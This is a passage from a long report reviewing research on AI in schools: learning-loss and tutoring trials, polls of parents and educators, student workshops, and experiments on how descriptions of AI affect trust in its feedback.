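These results do not refute the English trial, since the tools, the schools and the teachers' habits all differed. The Turkish teachers without the assistant could also use any other AI they liked, so the experiment compared a customised tool with whatever they chose for themselves. Sungu's suspicion that teachers lose their "personal voice" when they rely on generated material is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it because the researchers did not watch lessons or read the materials. Still, the experiment gives schools a good reason to ask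 pupils about their lessons before counting the time saved as a success.

### What stays true under any standard

In the first Turkish trial, students who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse on an exam without it. People can disagree about how much this matters, and someone who cares only about work done with AI may give it no weight. But the loss still happened, and a supplier who leaves it out is hiding a result. The size of the loss is statistically uncertain, probably between one and ten marks. The finding is also limited to one chatbot, in one school, on an exam taken straight after practice.

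Other studies have found a similar gap between assisted and unaided work. Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Contractor and Reyes report that those with an AI assistant did far better during training (by 1.67 standard deviations) but no better on an unaided test right afterwards. A week later they did somewhat better on one kind of task, though the difference could be due to chance.

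The most worrying evidence comes from an observational study rather than a trial. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and compared how their results changed as they took up AI at different times. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and they finished homework 30 percent faster, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Scores fell by 18 percent on the high school entrance exam and 24 percent on the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

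Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else, such as their interest in school, may have changed at the same time. Contractor and Reyes report that the losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students did just as well in exams. This pattern makes the finding more believable. If the study is right, an exam at the end of an eight-week trial could miss most of the harm.

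However, AI does not always weaken unaided performance. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised experiments that compared students with and without AI and tested everyone without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Nine of the experiments were in higher education, and the results ranged from clear gains to the loss in Turkey, so the average is a poor guide to how a given tool will affect a 12-year-old.

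Their own experiment tested ordinary ChatGPT, without safeguards, on 211 American undergraduates. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later their lead was 0.21, although a difference that size could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The setting helps explain the good result, because everyone spent about the same time on the task. Students could not use ChatGPT to finish early and do something else, as they can with homework.

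How students used ChatGPT also seemed to matter. Most users mainly asked it for explanations, and they kept their advantage after a week. The few who had it do the work submitted much better essays on the day but had no advantage on the later unaided essay. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Better evidence comes from six experiments that randomly steered some learners away from simply getting answers. In four of them, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests.

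Good evidence supports one part of the British standards, the rule that a product should offer hints before solutions. The rule makes a chatbot less harmful, and sometimes better than an unrestricted one, but it does not guarantee that students will learn more than they would from a textbook.

### Does it matter who pays?

Google has a stake in the Sierra Leone result. Google Cloud cites it on a product page, and Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* says the company's two latest studies show that AI can have a "profound" effect, though the technical report is far more cautious. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation also supported the trial, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026).

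The American Federation of Teachers wants research that industry does not fund, and industry funding has drawn criticism before. A 2018 opinion article in Education Week attacked Project RED, which had promoted a computer for every student. Intel, Hewlett-Packard and other companies funded the project, and its evidence that computers raised achievement came from what a self-selected group of educators believed had happened.

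Defenders of the Sierra Leone trial can point out that it was nothing like this. Google and Fab AI registered their plan in advance and hired outsiders to write the test and score it without knowing which students had used Gemini. The report also states plainly that the strongest students benefited most. These precautions make it hard to adjust a result afterwards, but they do not stop a company from choosing the question. Google chose to compare Gemini with ordinary lessons, over eight weeks, on a mathematics test. Even if every number in the report is right, a skeptical parent may not learn what they most want to know.

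Companies sometimes publish bad news. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of other people's research, warns that dependence on chatbots can impair memory and that general-purpose tools without safeguards can damage critical thinking. Publishing it counts in the company's favour, though that is easier than announcing that its own product failed a trial.

Another reply is that without company money there would be very little research. Boston University's *Evidence-Based AI in Learning (EVAL) Industry Collaborative* says that fewer than 10 percent of AI tools in education have had independent validation, and it offers to help companies test theirs. One of its stated aims is to "accelerate adoption", which is odd for an evaluator because some of the tools it tests will presumably turn out to be useless. Schools can also run trials themselves. *Evaluating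 AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes practitioner-led trials in England that compare Medly, an AI tutor for science exams taken at 16, with students' usual independent revision.

Funders outside the industry have interests too. World Bank staff, who had hoped that AI would bring tutoring to more children, collected the data on the Nigerian programme and wrote up the results. Bad research is also common whoever pays for it. *The problem with evidence production on AI in education* (Williamson, 2026) criticises the whole field for unsuitable control groups, a bias towards publishing positive results and inflated claims. It also discusses a prominent paper on ChatGPT that its publisher retracted.

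The trials so far are too few and too different to show whether company money inflates results. Google's 0.26 in Sierra Leone is close to the World Bank's 0.24 for English in Nigeria, but the subjects, tests and lessons differed greatly. Openness is easier to compare. The World Bank has put a package online for reproducing its Nigerian results, whereas the Sierra Leone trial's data and program files are not publicly available, according to its registry entry. Google is now running similar trials in several other countries and has promised to report on them as it goes. If one of them finds no benefit, outsiders will be able to see whether Google publishes that result as promptly and advertises it as widely as a positive one.

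## Who trusts AI in schools, who doubts it, and on what grounds?

In one 2026 American poll, 77 percent of parents wanted schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively. In another that year, 56 percent wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely. Many parents want both, because they distinguish learning about AI from using it, and using it now from using it later.

Both figures concern policies, so they don't measure trust directly. A parent who would ban chatbots from a nine-year-old's classroom may still depend on one at work.

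### Can parents want schools to teach AI and ban it?

The 77 percent figure comes from the National Parents Union's *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026). The organisation is a network of more than 1,800 parent groups, and its pollster questioned 1,528 parents of public school students from 7 to 11 September. In the same poll, 71 percent supported banning students from using AI chatbots during the school day. The two shares add up to 148 percent, so at least 48 percent of parents backed both.

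The 56 percent comes from a July YouGov survey of 2,000 parents of school-age children for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Another quarter wanted less AI in schools than there is now, as Terry reported in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026). But *56% of parents want AI fully blocked in schools. Will anyone listen?* (2026), an opinion article about the poll in The Christian Post, reports that only 22 percent of parents answered "not at all" when asked when schools should introduce AI. At least 34 percent therefore wanted schools to block AI but did not say that schools should never introduce it.

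The two questions reflect different visions. "Teach students to use AI tools effectively" implies that students will need these tools and that schools should prepare them. This is close to the vision of national competitiveness, and Keri Rodrigues, co-founder of the National Parents Union, says parents want children to be "globally competitive". Asking whether schools should block AI implies that it is a hazard schools can keep out, as in the vision of a protected childhood. As the sponsors report them, neither question specifies the child's age or whether a teacher would supervise.

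A school could satisfy most parents who gave both answers by teaching young children what AI is and why it makes mistakes, keeping chatbots away from them, and letting older students practise with a teacher. Rodrigues thinks these lessons should come before children get access to the tools, and New York City has combined a ban up to eighth grade with AI lessons in high school. But the answers conflict if "fully block" means until graduation, because students can hardly learn to use a tool well without using it, so they would have to practise at home.

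The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, also asked parents whether they would support "such a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools". *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that 75 percent said yes and 25 percent said no, which leaves nobody unsure. But in *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI*, Holquist (2026) found that 17.4 percent of surveyed parents of middle and high school students did not yet know whether AI would help or harm their child's education. Undecided parents would naturally choose a pause, so a question without an "unsure" option probably overstates opposition to AI.

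Other surveys gave parents more ways to express limited support. In Holquist's survey for the research organisation Child Trends, 57.6 percent of parents wanted schools to teach responsible AI use in all classes, and 28.8 percent wanted it taught only in specific ones, such as computer science. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, let parents choose whether AI should be a required subject, an optional subject, or a classroom tool without its own course, or should have no place in school for now. The table shows how many parents chose the restrictive answer to each question.

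| Poll of American parents | Date | Restrictive answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | July 2026 | Pause the introduction of AI into schools | 75% |
| National Parents Union | September 2026 | Ban chatbots during the school day | 71% |
| Institute for Family Studies, reported by Terry | July 2026 | Fully block students' use of AI | 56% |
| Morning Consult for IBM | July 2026 | AI does not belong in school "at this time" | 28% |
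| Institute for Family Studies, reported by The Christian Post | July 2026 | Never introduce AI | 22% |
| Child Trends, reported by Holquist | Published August 2026 | Do not teach responsible AI use at all | 13.5% |

Four of these figures date from the same month, so a shift in opinion cannot explain why they differ. The samples differ, but question wording is a more plausible explanation, especially for the three very different answers within a single poll. The National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026) bases its headline on a survey of 2,053 parents, also from July.

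The wording of poll questions probably matters more because opinions are still unsettled. Sparks reported that in a June 2025 poll of 1,005 American adults, 49 percent supported teachers using AI to prepare lessons, down from 62 percent a year earlier. A district that wants to know what its parents think should ask about a specific use, such as a ten-year-old practising fractions with a chatbot while the teacher watches.

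### How sponsors retell the answers

The National Parents Union sums up its polling as "Protect and prepare", as opposed to "ban and abandon". To show that few parents want a ban, the group says on its website that one in eight think schools should stay away from AI altogether. The figure appears to come from its *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026), the questionnaire for an earlier poll of 1,527 parents. That poll asked how important various tasks were for the child's school in the coming year, and 12 percent said the school should not focus "at all" on teaching effective AI use. A parent might give that answer because the school has weak reading results, without wanting it to avoid AI.

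The website also reports that 63 percent called teaching effective AI use a "priority". In the questionnaire, only 17 percent chose it as one of the most important things for the school to focus on, and the other 46 percent called it important but not among the most important. By comparison, 73 percent chose supporting students' academic needs as one of the most important.

The Institute for Family Studies wants lawmakers to have more freedom to govern AI, but it describes support for a pause as "far from a simple 'no' to new technologies". That is closer to the National Parents Union's reading than the headlines suggest.

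Its poll also suggests that some people judge AI from more than one vision. According to The Christian Post, 77 percent of parents said AI would undermine learning and 51 percent said it could give children valuable skills for work, so at least 28 percent must have said both. These parents seem to hold two visions, and which one they express may depend on whether they are asked about jobs or learning. If so, predicting a parent's judgement would require knowing both which visions they find attractive and which they put first when the two conflict.

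### Where parents and educators differ

Morning Consult asked the same questions of 1,029 parents and 1,019 educators, including 626 classroom teachers as well as school leaders and specialists. Twelve percent of the educators thought AI did not belong in school, less than half the share of parents who thought so. Educators were also more likely to want AI literacy as a required or optional subject (59 percent, compared with 40 percent of parents).

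The 40 percent may understate the share of parents who want schools to teach AI, because it leaves out the 32 percent who called AI a useful classroom tool that does not need its own class. A parent who wanted every teacher to cover AI, as most did in the Child Trends survey, might reasonably have chosen that answer. In all, 72 percent of parents gave AI some place in school.

Educators and parents differed more about whether schools and students were ready. Half of the educators said their students understood what AI is and how it works, but only 30 percent of parents agreed. Eighty-three percent of educators felt prepared to teach AI literacy, and 66 percent of parents had confidence in them. Education Week reported the parents' confidence as a sign that most of them think schools are ready, although only 16 percent of parents said schools were adapting well to AI.

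Educators' confidence may come more from using AI than from training. In the IBM survey, 84 percent of educators had used AI tools, compared with 65 percent of parents. But Rubin, in *Survey*, cites a separate 2026 survey by the group Educators for Excellence in which 43 percent of teachers had received no training and fewer than a quarter felt adequately trained to help students use AI well.

About two-thirds of parents in the IBM survey agreed that AI could help teachers personalise learning, prepare students for careers and make learning more accessible, while 77 percent in the other July poll expected it to undermine learning. The format of IBM's question may explain some of the difference. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, and IBM, which sells AI, offered three benefits and no harms. A parent could also sincerely hold both views, expecting AI to help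 a teacher adapt lessons and to tempt a child to skip the work.

Parents and educators agreed most closely that parents should have a say in how their child's classroom uses AI, a view held by 77 percent of parents and 75 percent of educators in the IBM survey.

Parents may also trust the people who choose a tool more than the tool itself. The NEU's *Parents back unions' urgent call to make education staff central* reports a British poll in which 80 percent of parents trusted educators to make decisions about AI in education, and 56 percent trusted the government and regulators. Nine education unions published the poll in January 2026 to argue for more influence over AI, so the question they chose served their case. The result still fits the American study in which teachers and students said their relationship affected whether they would trust an AI system.

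That relationship may be under strain. Ipsos (2026) polled American teachers for the broadcaster NPR and found that 49 percent thought trust between teachers and students had worsened over the past ten years, while 12 percent thought it had improved. Suspicion over AI-written homework could be one cause, but Ipsos did not mention AI in the question, and those ten years also include the pandemic.

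### Students use AI without fully trusting it

Teenagers are more hopeful about AI than their parents. In November 2025 surveys for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported by Education Week, 58 percent of 1,100 American teenagers expected AI to have a positive effect on their learning, compared with 41 percent of 1,244 parents. The surveys also asked whether relying on AI to complete assignments was unethical, or innovative and worth encouraging. Among parents, 52 percent chose "unethical" and 32 percent "innovative", while 52 percent of teenagers chose "innovative". The question makes respondents choose between two criteria, ethics and novelty, but a practice can be both innovative and unethical.

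Teenagers also have doubts. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70 percent of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork even though students knew it could threaten their learning. Nearly two-thirds of those users had it do some of their critical thinking. Common Sense Media (2026) found a similar generational difference in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, where teenagers mostly saw AI as a tool, while parents mostly worried about it.

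Using AI may make people more favourable towards it. The newsletter psychoftech describes a University of Southern California survey of more than 1,000 adults and 348 teenagers in which both groups were wary of AI, but heavier users were more positive. That could also be because people who already like AI use it more.

### What 22 young people wanted to keep

Surveys can show that students have mixed feelings about AI, but workshops are better at showing how those feelings relate to each other. In mid-2024, Ross and colleagues held 16 workshops with 22 young people at three British schools. These were a secondary school in Edinburgh (participants aged 16 to 17), a school in Norfolk (17 to 18) and an Edinburgh school for pupils with additional needs (13 to 16). The published findings cover only the participants who could speak.

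The researchers worked with artists to get beyond the answers students usually give in school. Participants drew maps of the technology in their daily lives, made collages of what they thought generative AI looked like, and experimented with chatbots and image generators. They also imagined the year 2074 and made protest placards addressed to the technology companies of the time.

The students were often critical of AI. Some pictured it as a beautiful sphere with a dangerous blob underneath, and said the beauty was partly how AI was sold to them. The Edinburgh students wanted to "see the working out" before they trusted an answer. Those in Norfolk doubted that seemingly neutral tools were neutral, and did not know what the companies behind them intended. Several thought the real threat came from the people who design or misuse AI.

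But the students hardly applied this criticism to school, where they wanted to preserve both schooling and the effort it demands. They liked AI for correcting mistakes and finding information quickly, but thought that having it do their coursework would make them lazy and lead them to do badly in exams. If AI's work became impossible to tell from a student's, they would rather have all assessment supervised than redesigned. On one placard, they used Albert Camus's essay on Sisyphus, who rolls a boulder uphill for ever, to argue that people should work for success and not have it served to them.

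They also assumed that any AI in school would be safe. One participant described malicious uses as "sort of different AI" from the kind a school would allow. Although they distrusted technology companies, they trusted schools to protect them from those companies' products.

The workshops cannot show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers concentrated on what they found striking and did not count opinions. The image generators may also have discouraged radical ideas, because they depicted future schools with rows of desks and Victorian buildings.

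Ross and colleagues worried that their own method might damage this trust. A common response to the risks of AI is to teach students to examine it critically. But a student who learns that the school's chatbot collects data usually cannot refuse to use it. The lesson then shifts responsibility onto the student, and could make them cynical about a place where they had felt safe. The researchers came to doubt whether it was responsible to ask young people to deal with these problems at all.

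Their worry is reasonable, but if students' trust is mistaken, keeping them uninformed to preserve it would be worse. Under the British product standards, for example, companies have so far publicly assessed their own compliance, so students may be relying on checks that no independent body has made. Ross and colleagues accept that the trust may be unjustified and want schools to earn it. They also want students who are taught to be critical to have a way to act, and point to Scotland, where advocates can support children whose rights a school has not respected. A school could similarly let students report problems with a tool to someone with the authority to suspend it.

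### Which doubts could evidence answer?

Some people trust AI in schools because they expect children to need it at work. In the National Parents Union's May poll, 53 percent of parents thought AI skills would be essential or very important for good career opportunities. Others trust it because they have found it useful themselves, or because they rely on a teacher's judgement. The reasons for doubt are just as varied, and more research would help with only some of them.

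Accuracy is the easiest to test. A school can give a mathematics tutor several hundred problems from its own curriculum and count the errors, then repeat the test when the company updates the model. Such a test would not fully satisfy the Edinburgh students, who wanted to follow the reasoning as well as get the right answer. An error count also cannot show whether a chatbot handles a political question fairly, because people disagree about what a fair answer is.

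Whether AI causes lost learning is also largely a question of evidence, though it takes longer to answer. Trials that measure unaided performance months later could show whether a particular tool harms students of a particular age. Many parents seem open to such evidence. Rubin reports that 81 percent in the September poll wanted to stop schools buying technology "not proven to be safe and effective for learning". That is skepticism rather than refusal. Parents would still have to agree on what "effective" means, and test scores would not persuade someone who values hard work for its own sake, as the student with the Camus placard may have done.

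Parents in Holquist's survey most often ranked cheating as their top concern. Researchers can measure how often students hand in AI's work as their own, and schools can see whether supervised tests reduce it, but both first need a rule about what counts as cheating. If one teacher allows AI to suggest an essay outline and another forbids it, data can't show which teacher is right, so the school has to decide and tell its students.

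An audit can establish what a company does with children's data, which many parents don't know. In a survey of American mothers that Education Week described, 39 percent did not know that technology tools collected their children's data or did not understand how. An audit might reassure them or confirm their fears, but it would not change the mind of a parent who thinks a company should hold no record of a child's mistakes, even a secure one.

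Distrust of commercial motives is harder to address because it makes people doubt the evidence too. One mother in that survey did not want the industry to use children as "guinea pigs", and added that calling something an educational tool does not make it one. The Christian Post article argues against AI by citing the estimated $30 billion that American schools spent on laptops and tablets over the past decade, after similar promises of personalised learning. Independent trials, published whatever their results, would help parents who fear that companies exaggerate, but not those who object to anyone profiting from children's schoolwork.

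Trial results cannot resolve complaints about having no say, because those complaints are about who made the decision. In the British unions' poll, only 38 percent of parents said anyone had consulted them about AI in their child's education, and 58 percent of those never consulted wanted to be. In a February 2026 poll of 1,511 American parents, reported by Education Week, 40 percent felt they knew enough to help decide their school's AI policy, and another 39 percent wanted to take part but needed more information first.

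Schools can address this before the research is complete. A Massachusetts principal, for example, held an evening meeting to explain the school's AI policy to parents. Such a meeting gives parents some of the information they lack, but those who want a say would need to attend one while the school can still change the policy.

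## Does what people are told about AI change how far they trust it?

Experiments can show whether a description of AI makes people trust it, by keeping the system or the text the same and changing only what participants are told about it. Opinion polls cannot show this, because people who already like AI may be more willing to believe good things about it. In several experiments of this kind, the description changed how people rated AI, sometimes by a lot, but had a much less consistent effect on what they did.

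### The same feedback from a different author

In *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy (2025) gave 472 higher education students two pieces of feedback each on their own writing, one from a teacher and one from generative AI. The students rated both, then rated them again after learning which was which. Ratings fell for the AI feedback and rose for the teacher's, whatever the students' gender, field or level of study. In *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al.*, a blog post about the paper, Glessmer (2025) adds that most students had already guessed that the better feedback came from the teacher. Once they knew the source, they also found the AI feedback less genuine, meaning less authentic and sincere.

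The judgement about sincerity is reasonable, since a comment can hardly be sincere if nobody meant it. Marking down the comment's quality is harder to defend. Knowing who wrote a comment can help a student who has no way of checking it, but here it was misleading. *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) used expert scores to compare 979 pieces of feedback and found AI and human feedback about equally good. Students' ratings depended more on how credible they thought the provider was than on the quality of the feedback.

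Students who rate the same text twice can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, which may exaggerate the effect. When each student sees only one label, this problem doesn't arise, and researchers have found less bias. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students read prepared feedback labelled as coming from either educators or a language model. They preferred the more detailed feedback, with worked examples and references to the text, whichever label it had. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, 52 advanced learners of Chinese all received AI feedback on an essay. Those who thought a teacher had written it rated it higher on all seven measures, but the differences could easily have arisen by chance. By the earlier sample-size formula, two groups of 26 can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.78 standard deviations or more, so the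 experiment could have missed a moderate bias.

The direction of the bias also varies. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which one team found that people trusted a provider more, particularly its expertise, when they thought it was AI, and another team found the opposite. In a 2009 study, some students discounted praise from a "computer" because they assumed it praised everybody.

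Vu and colleagues' own experiment used live tutoring instead of labelled written comments. Twenty-seven computer science students had two tutoring sessions by text chat. They were told that one tutor was human and the other was AI, but the same human tutor typed the replies in both. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, however, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its encouragement artificial. Some also felt pressure not to make mistakes or ask too many questions when they thought the tutor was human.

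### Working harder for a human

Ratings may not show a change in effort. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) recorded how long 148 adults worked on an online tutorial about making pictures with code. The same language model wrote everyone's feedback. Two groups knew the feedback came from AI, and one received it after five seconds, the other after 60. A third group also waited 60 seconds but was told that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant. Comparing the two groups that waited 60 seconds separates the effect of the label from the effect of the delay.

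Participants who believed in the assistant worked 28 percent longer than those who had waited just as long for AI feedback, an effect size of 0.61. This result did not meet the strict threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. More seriously, the main comparison leaves out the 23 of 50 people in the assistant group who did not believe the story. These 23 worked 0.70 standard deviations less than people who knew they had AI feedback, and they wrote simpler programs.

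Random assignment supports comparing everyone who was told a human assistant wrote the feedback with everyone who was told AI wrote it. A rough average of believers and disbelievers gives 0.54 × 0.61 − 0.46 × 0.70, or almost zero, so on average, claiming that a human wrote the feedback did not increase working time. The claim may have encouraged those who believed it and put off those who didn't. But the researchers asked about belief only after the tutorial, so some people may have become suspicious because they were already bored or had received an odd comment.

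The result matters to teachers who draft feedback with AI and send it under their own names. If disbelief reduces effort, students who notice might work less than students whose teacher had been open about using AI. Interviews in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) suggest why. The one student interviewed accepted AI's wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading. Another participant thought that parents who discovered a message was written by AI would take it as a sign of indifference to their child. Both saw the use of AI as partly a sign of how much attention a teacher had paid.

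### Telling people what a chatbot wants

An older experiment comes closer to presenting a vision of what AI is for, because participants were told about a chatbot's motives rather than who wrote a comment. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues randomly divided 310 adults into three groups before they talked with a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes. One group read that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and the third that it would try to manipulate them. About half of the participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about the chatbot.

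| What participants read | GPT-3 is trustworthy | GPT-3 gives effective advice | ELIZA is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| It will try to manipulate you | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |

For GPT-3, trust differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between people who read the caring description and those who read the manipulative one, a large effect for a few sentences. Compared with the neutral description, the caring one raised trust by about 0.3 and the manipulative one lowered it by about 0.4. But the manipulative description hardly changed what people thought of the advice, so participants could suspect the chatbot's motives and still find it as useful as the neutral group did.

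The description made no difference with ELIZA, which participants found repetitive and often nonsensical. A chatbot apparently has to work reasonably well before a flattering description can help. Today's models are far better than GPT-3, so descriptions could matter more now. But most people have now used chatbots themselves, and may pay less attention to what someone else tells them.

Participants did not always believe what they read. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 percent of those who read the caring description believed it, but only 44 percent of those who read the manipulative one did. Trust differed more by the motive participants ended up seeing in the chatbot. People who thought GPT-3 was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, and those who thought it manipulative rated it at 2.38. That gap is more than twice the gap between the groups given those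 two descriptions, but it is only a correlation. A bad conversation could make someone both distrust a chatbot and suspect its motives.

Ed Finn, one of the researchers, argues more broadly in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that the stories people bring to AI, such as the one about killer robots, influence how their conversations with it go. The experiment supports this for a short description that people read just before a chat. It doesn't show whether films or government strategies have the same influence, which is harder to test.

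### The placebo effect of the word "AI"

Sometimes the word "AI" alone raises expectations. Kosch and colleagues, in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), told participants that a new AI system would analyse their webcam image and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. It did neither. Participants still expected to do better with the system and afterwards thought they had, but they made about as many errors as before.

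A newer experiment found an even more limited effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and described it as AI-assisted for part of the session. The students expected to perform better with the "AI" mouse. But after using it, they rated it no easier to use than the same mouse without the label, and their speed and accuracy did not change.

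These results suggest that asking users how much an educational AI helped them may not be a reliable way to evaluate it. In the Turkish trial, students who used the safeguarded chatbot wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. Their success on the practice problems may explain this, but high expectations of AI could also have contributed.

People can also keep high expectations of an AI system after being warned about it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, with and without the help of a sham AI system. They told about half of the participants that the system had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress. These participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and half of them had to answer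 questions about it correctly before they could continue. That half rated their expected performance with the system at 4.59, on a scale where 4 meant no difference, compared with 5.11 for the others. Failing to read the warning closely therefore explained only some of the optimism.

This finding gives some support to the idea that visions shape judgement, because it suggests that people's existing beliefs can outweigh a description they have just read. But it does not show where those beliefs came from. They could reflect years of public promises about AI, or just good experiences with search engines and spelling checkers.

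One warning lowered trust in the mental health chatbot, while another barely affected expectations of the letter task. A likely reason is that the warnings concerned different things. People can expect a system to perform well without trusting it with private information.

### What predicts teachers' trust?

Most research on teachers consists of surveys, which cannot establish cause. In *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 508 schoolteachers between November 2022 and June 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Teachers rated their trust in educational AI, its benefits and their concerns on five-point scales. The benefit and concern ratings together accounted for 49 percent of the variation in trust. Among teachers with the same level of concern, each extra point for benefits was associated with 0.45 more points of trust.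 Each extra point of concern was associated with 0.36 fewer points of trust.

Part of this link may come from the questionnaire itself. All three scales draw on the same earlier questionnaire, and a teacher who agrees that AI can help manage a class will probably also say they would trust it in their classroom. The survey therefore shows that favourable opinions go together, which is less informative than the 49 percent figure makes it seem.

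Teachers' average trust in AI was about 3.7 in Brazil and Israel, 3.4 in Japan, 3.2 in Sweden, 3.0 in Norway and 2.9 in the United States. Norwegian teachers scored 0.72 lower than comparable Brazilian teachers, but the gap shrank to 0.28 once Viberg and colleagues allowed for the benefits each teacher saw in AI and the concerns each had. The gap for American teachers fell from 0.65 to 0.18.

This pattern would appear if a national vision affected trust by directing teachers' attention to certain benefits and harms, but also if the Norwegian teachers had simply used worse software. The samples do not represent whole countries, since the American teachers all came from one school district in New York State. A far broader study, *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026), found that teachers saw benefits and risks at the same time. It also found wide differences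 between countries, but does not show what causes them either.

In the six-country survey, teachers with a more accurate idea of what AI is trusted it slightly more. Age, gender and level of education did not predict trust. This could mean that explaining AI to teachers increases their trust, or that teachers who already trust AI make more effort to learn about it.

Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, tried to raise trust. As Viberg and colleagues describe it, the programme taught schoolteachers about AI-powered assessment and dealt with some of their misconceptions. By the end, the teachers were more willing to use such tools. A change over a course is better evidence than a single survey, but practice or enthusiastic colleagues may have caused the change, and some teachers may have wanted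 to please the trainers. The full title also describes raising trust as a way to "improve" it, although a good course about an unreliable tool should lower teachers' trust in that tool.

The kind of explanation matters too. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) showed 41 chemistry teachers an AI system's recommendations with different kinds of explanation. Teachers understood explanations based on the subject better than those based on data. A subject-based explanation might be "this student confuses atoms with ions", and a data-based one "this student's answers resemble those of a low-scoring group". Teachers who understood a recommendation better also tended to trust and accept it more. The researchers varied the explanations, but the link between understanding and trust is a correlation. Teachers also considered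 whether a recommendation fitted their views on teaching and would reduce their workload.

### Saying "I trust it" and relying on it

A description may change people's ratings without changing their behaviour, or may even shift the two in opposite directions. In the experiment with learners of Chinese, those who thought AI had written their feedback rated it slightly lower but made significantly more changes to their essays. The researchers suggest they worried less about being judged. In another study, which von Felten and colleagues cite, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it without changing how far they followed its advice.

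Interviews give some idea of why students may rely on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) compared how eight students responded to human and AI explanations. The students trusted human experts more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. They relied more on AI because it was always available and they could use it anonymously. Eight students are too few to establish a general pattern, though some of Vu and colleagues' participants felt the same pressure with a tutor they believed was human.

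The survey *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct link between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it. Trust was linked to intention only indirectly, because students who trusted the chatbot more also found it more useful and easier to use. Heavy use at a school might therefore reflect convenience rather than trust.

Reliance also depends on what is at stake. Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) were happy for AI to grade their practice work but wanted a human to check any grade that counted. A single question about whether they trust the grader would miss this distinction. By the definition of trust used here, only grades that count really test it, because a mistake in a practice grade hardly matters.

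### What a stronger test would need

These experiments told participants different things about who had written some feedback, what a chatbot's motives were or whether a tool contained AI. None of them varied what a school said the tool was for, which is the part of a vision that should affect the criteria people use to judge it. Most lasted minutes or hours and involved adults. A ministry can repeat its vision for years and build it into budgets and training, which might have a much stronger effect than a label. The effect could also be weaker, because an experiment draws attention to a label that people in a busy school might ignore.

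A better test would divide schools at random into three groups, give them all the same homework chatbot, and vary only its stated purpose. Schools in the first group would tell teachers, parents and students that the chatbot was there to save teachers' time, those in the second that it prepared students for work, and those in the third that it helped students think independently. Head teachers would repeat the message in meetings and letters for a year, while the software and the rules for using it stayed the same. All three statements could be true of the same chatbot, so the test would not require schools to deceive anyone.

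Early in the year, the researchers would ask people how far they trusted the chatbot and what evidence they would need before deciding to keep it. At the end of the year, everyone would see the same mixed results, perhaps two hours saved a week and slightly lower scores on unaided tests. If visions shape judgement, the groups should reach different verdicts, and the criteria they named earlier should predict those verdicts. To measure reliance, the researchers could plant a few wrong hints, count how many students followed them, and correct the errors straight away.

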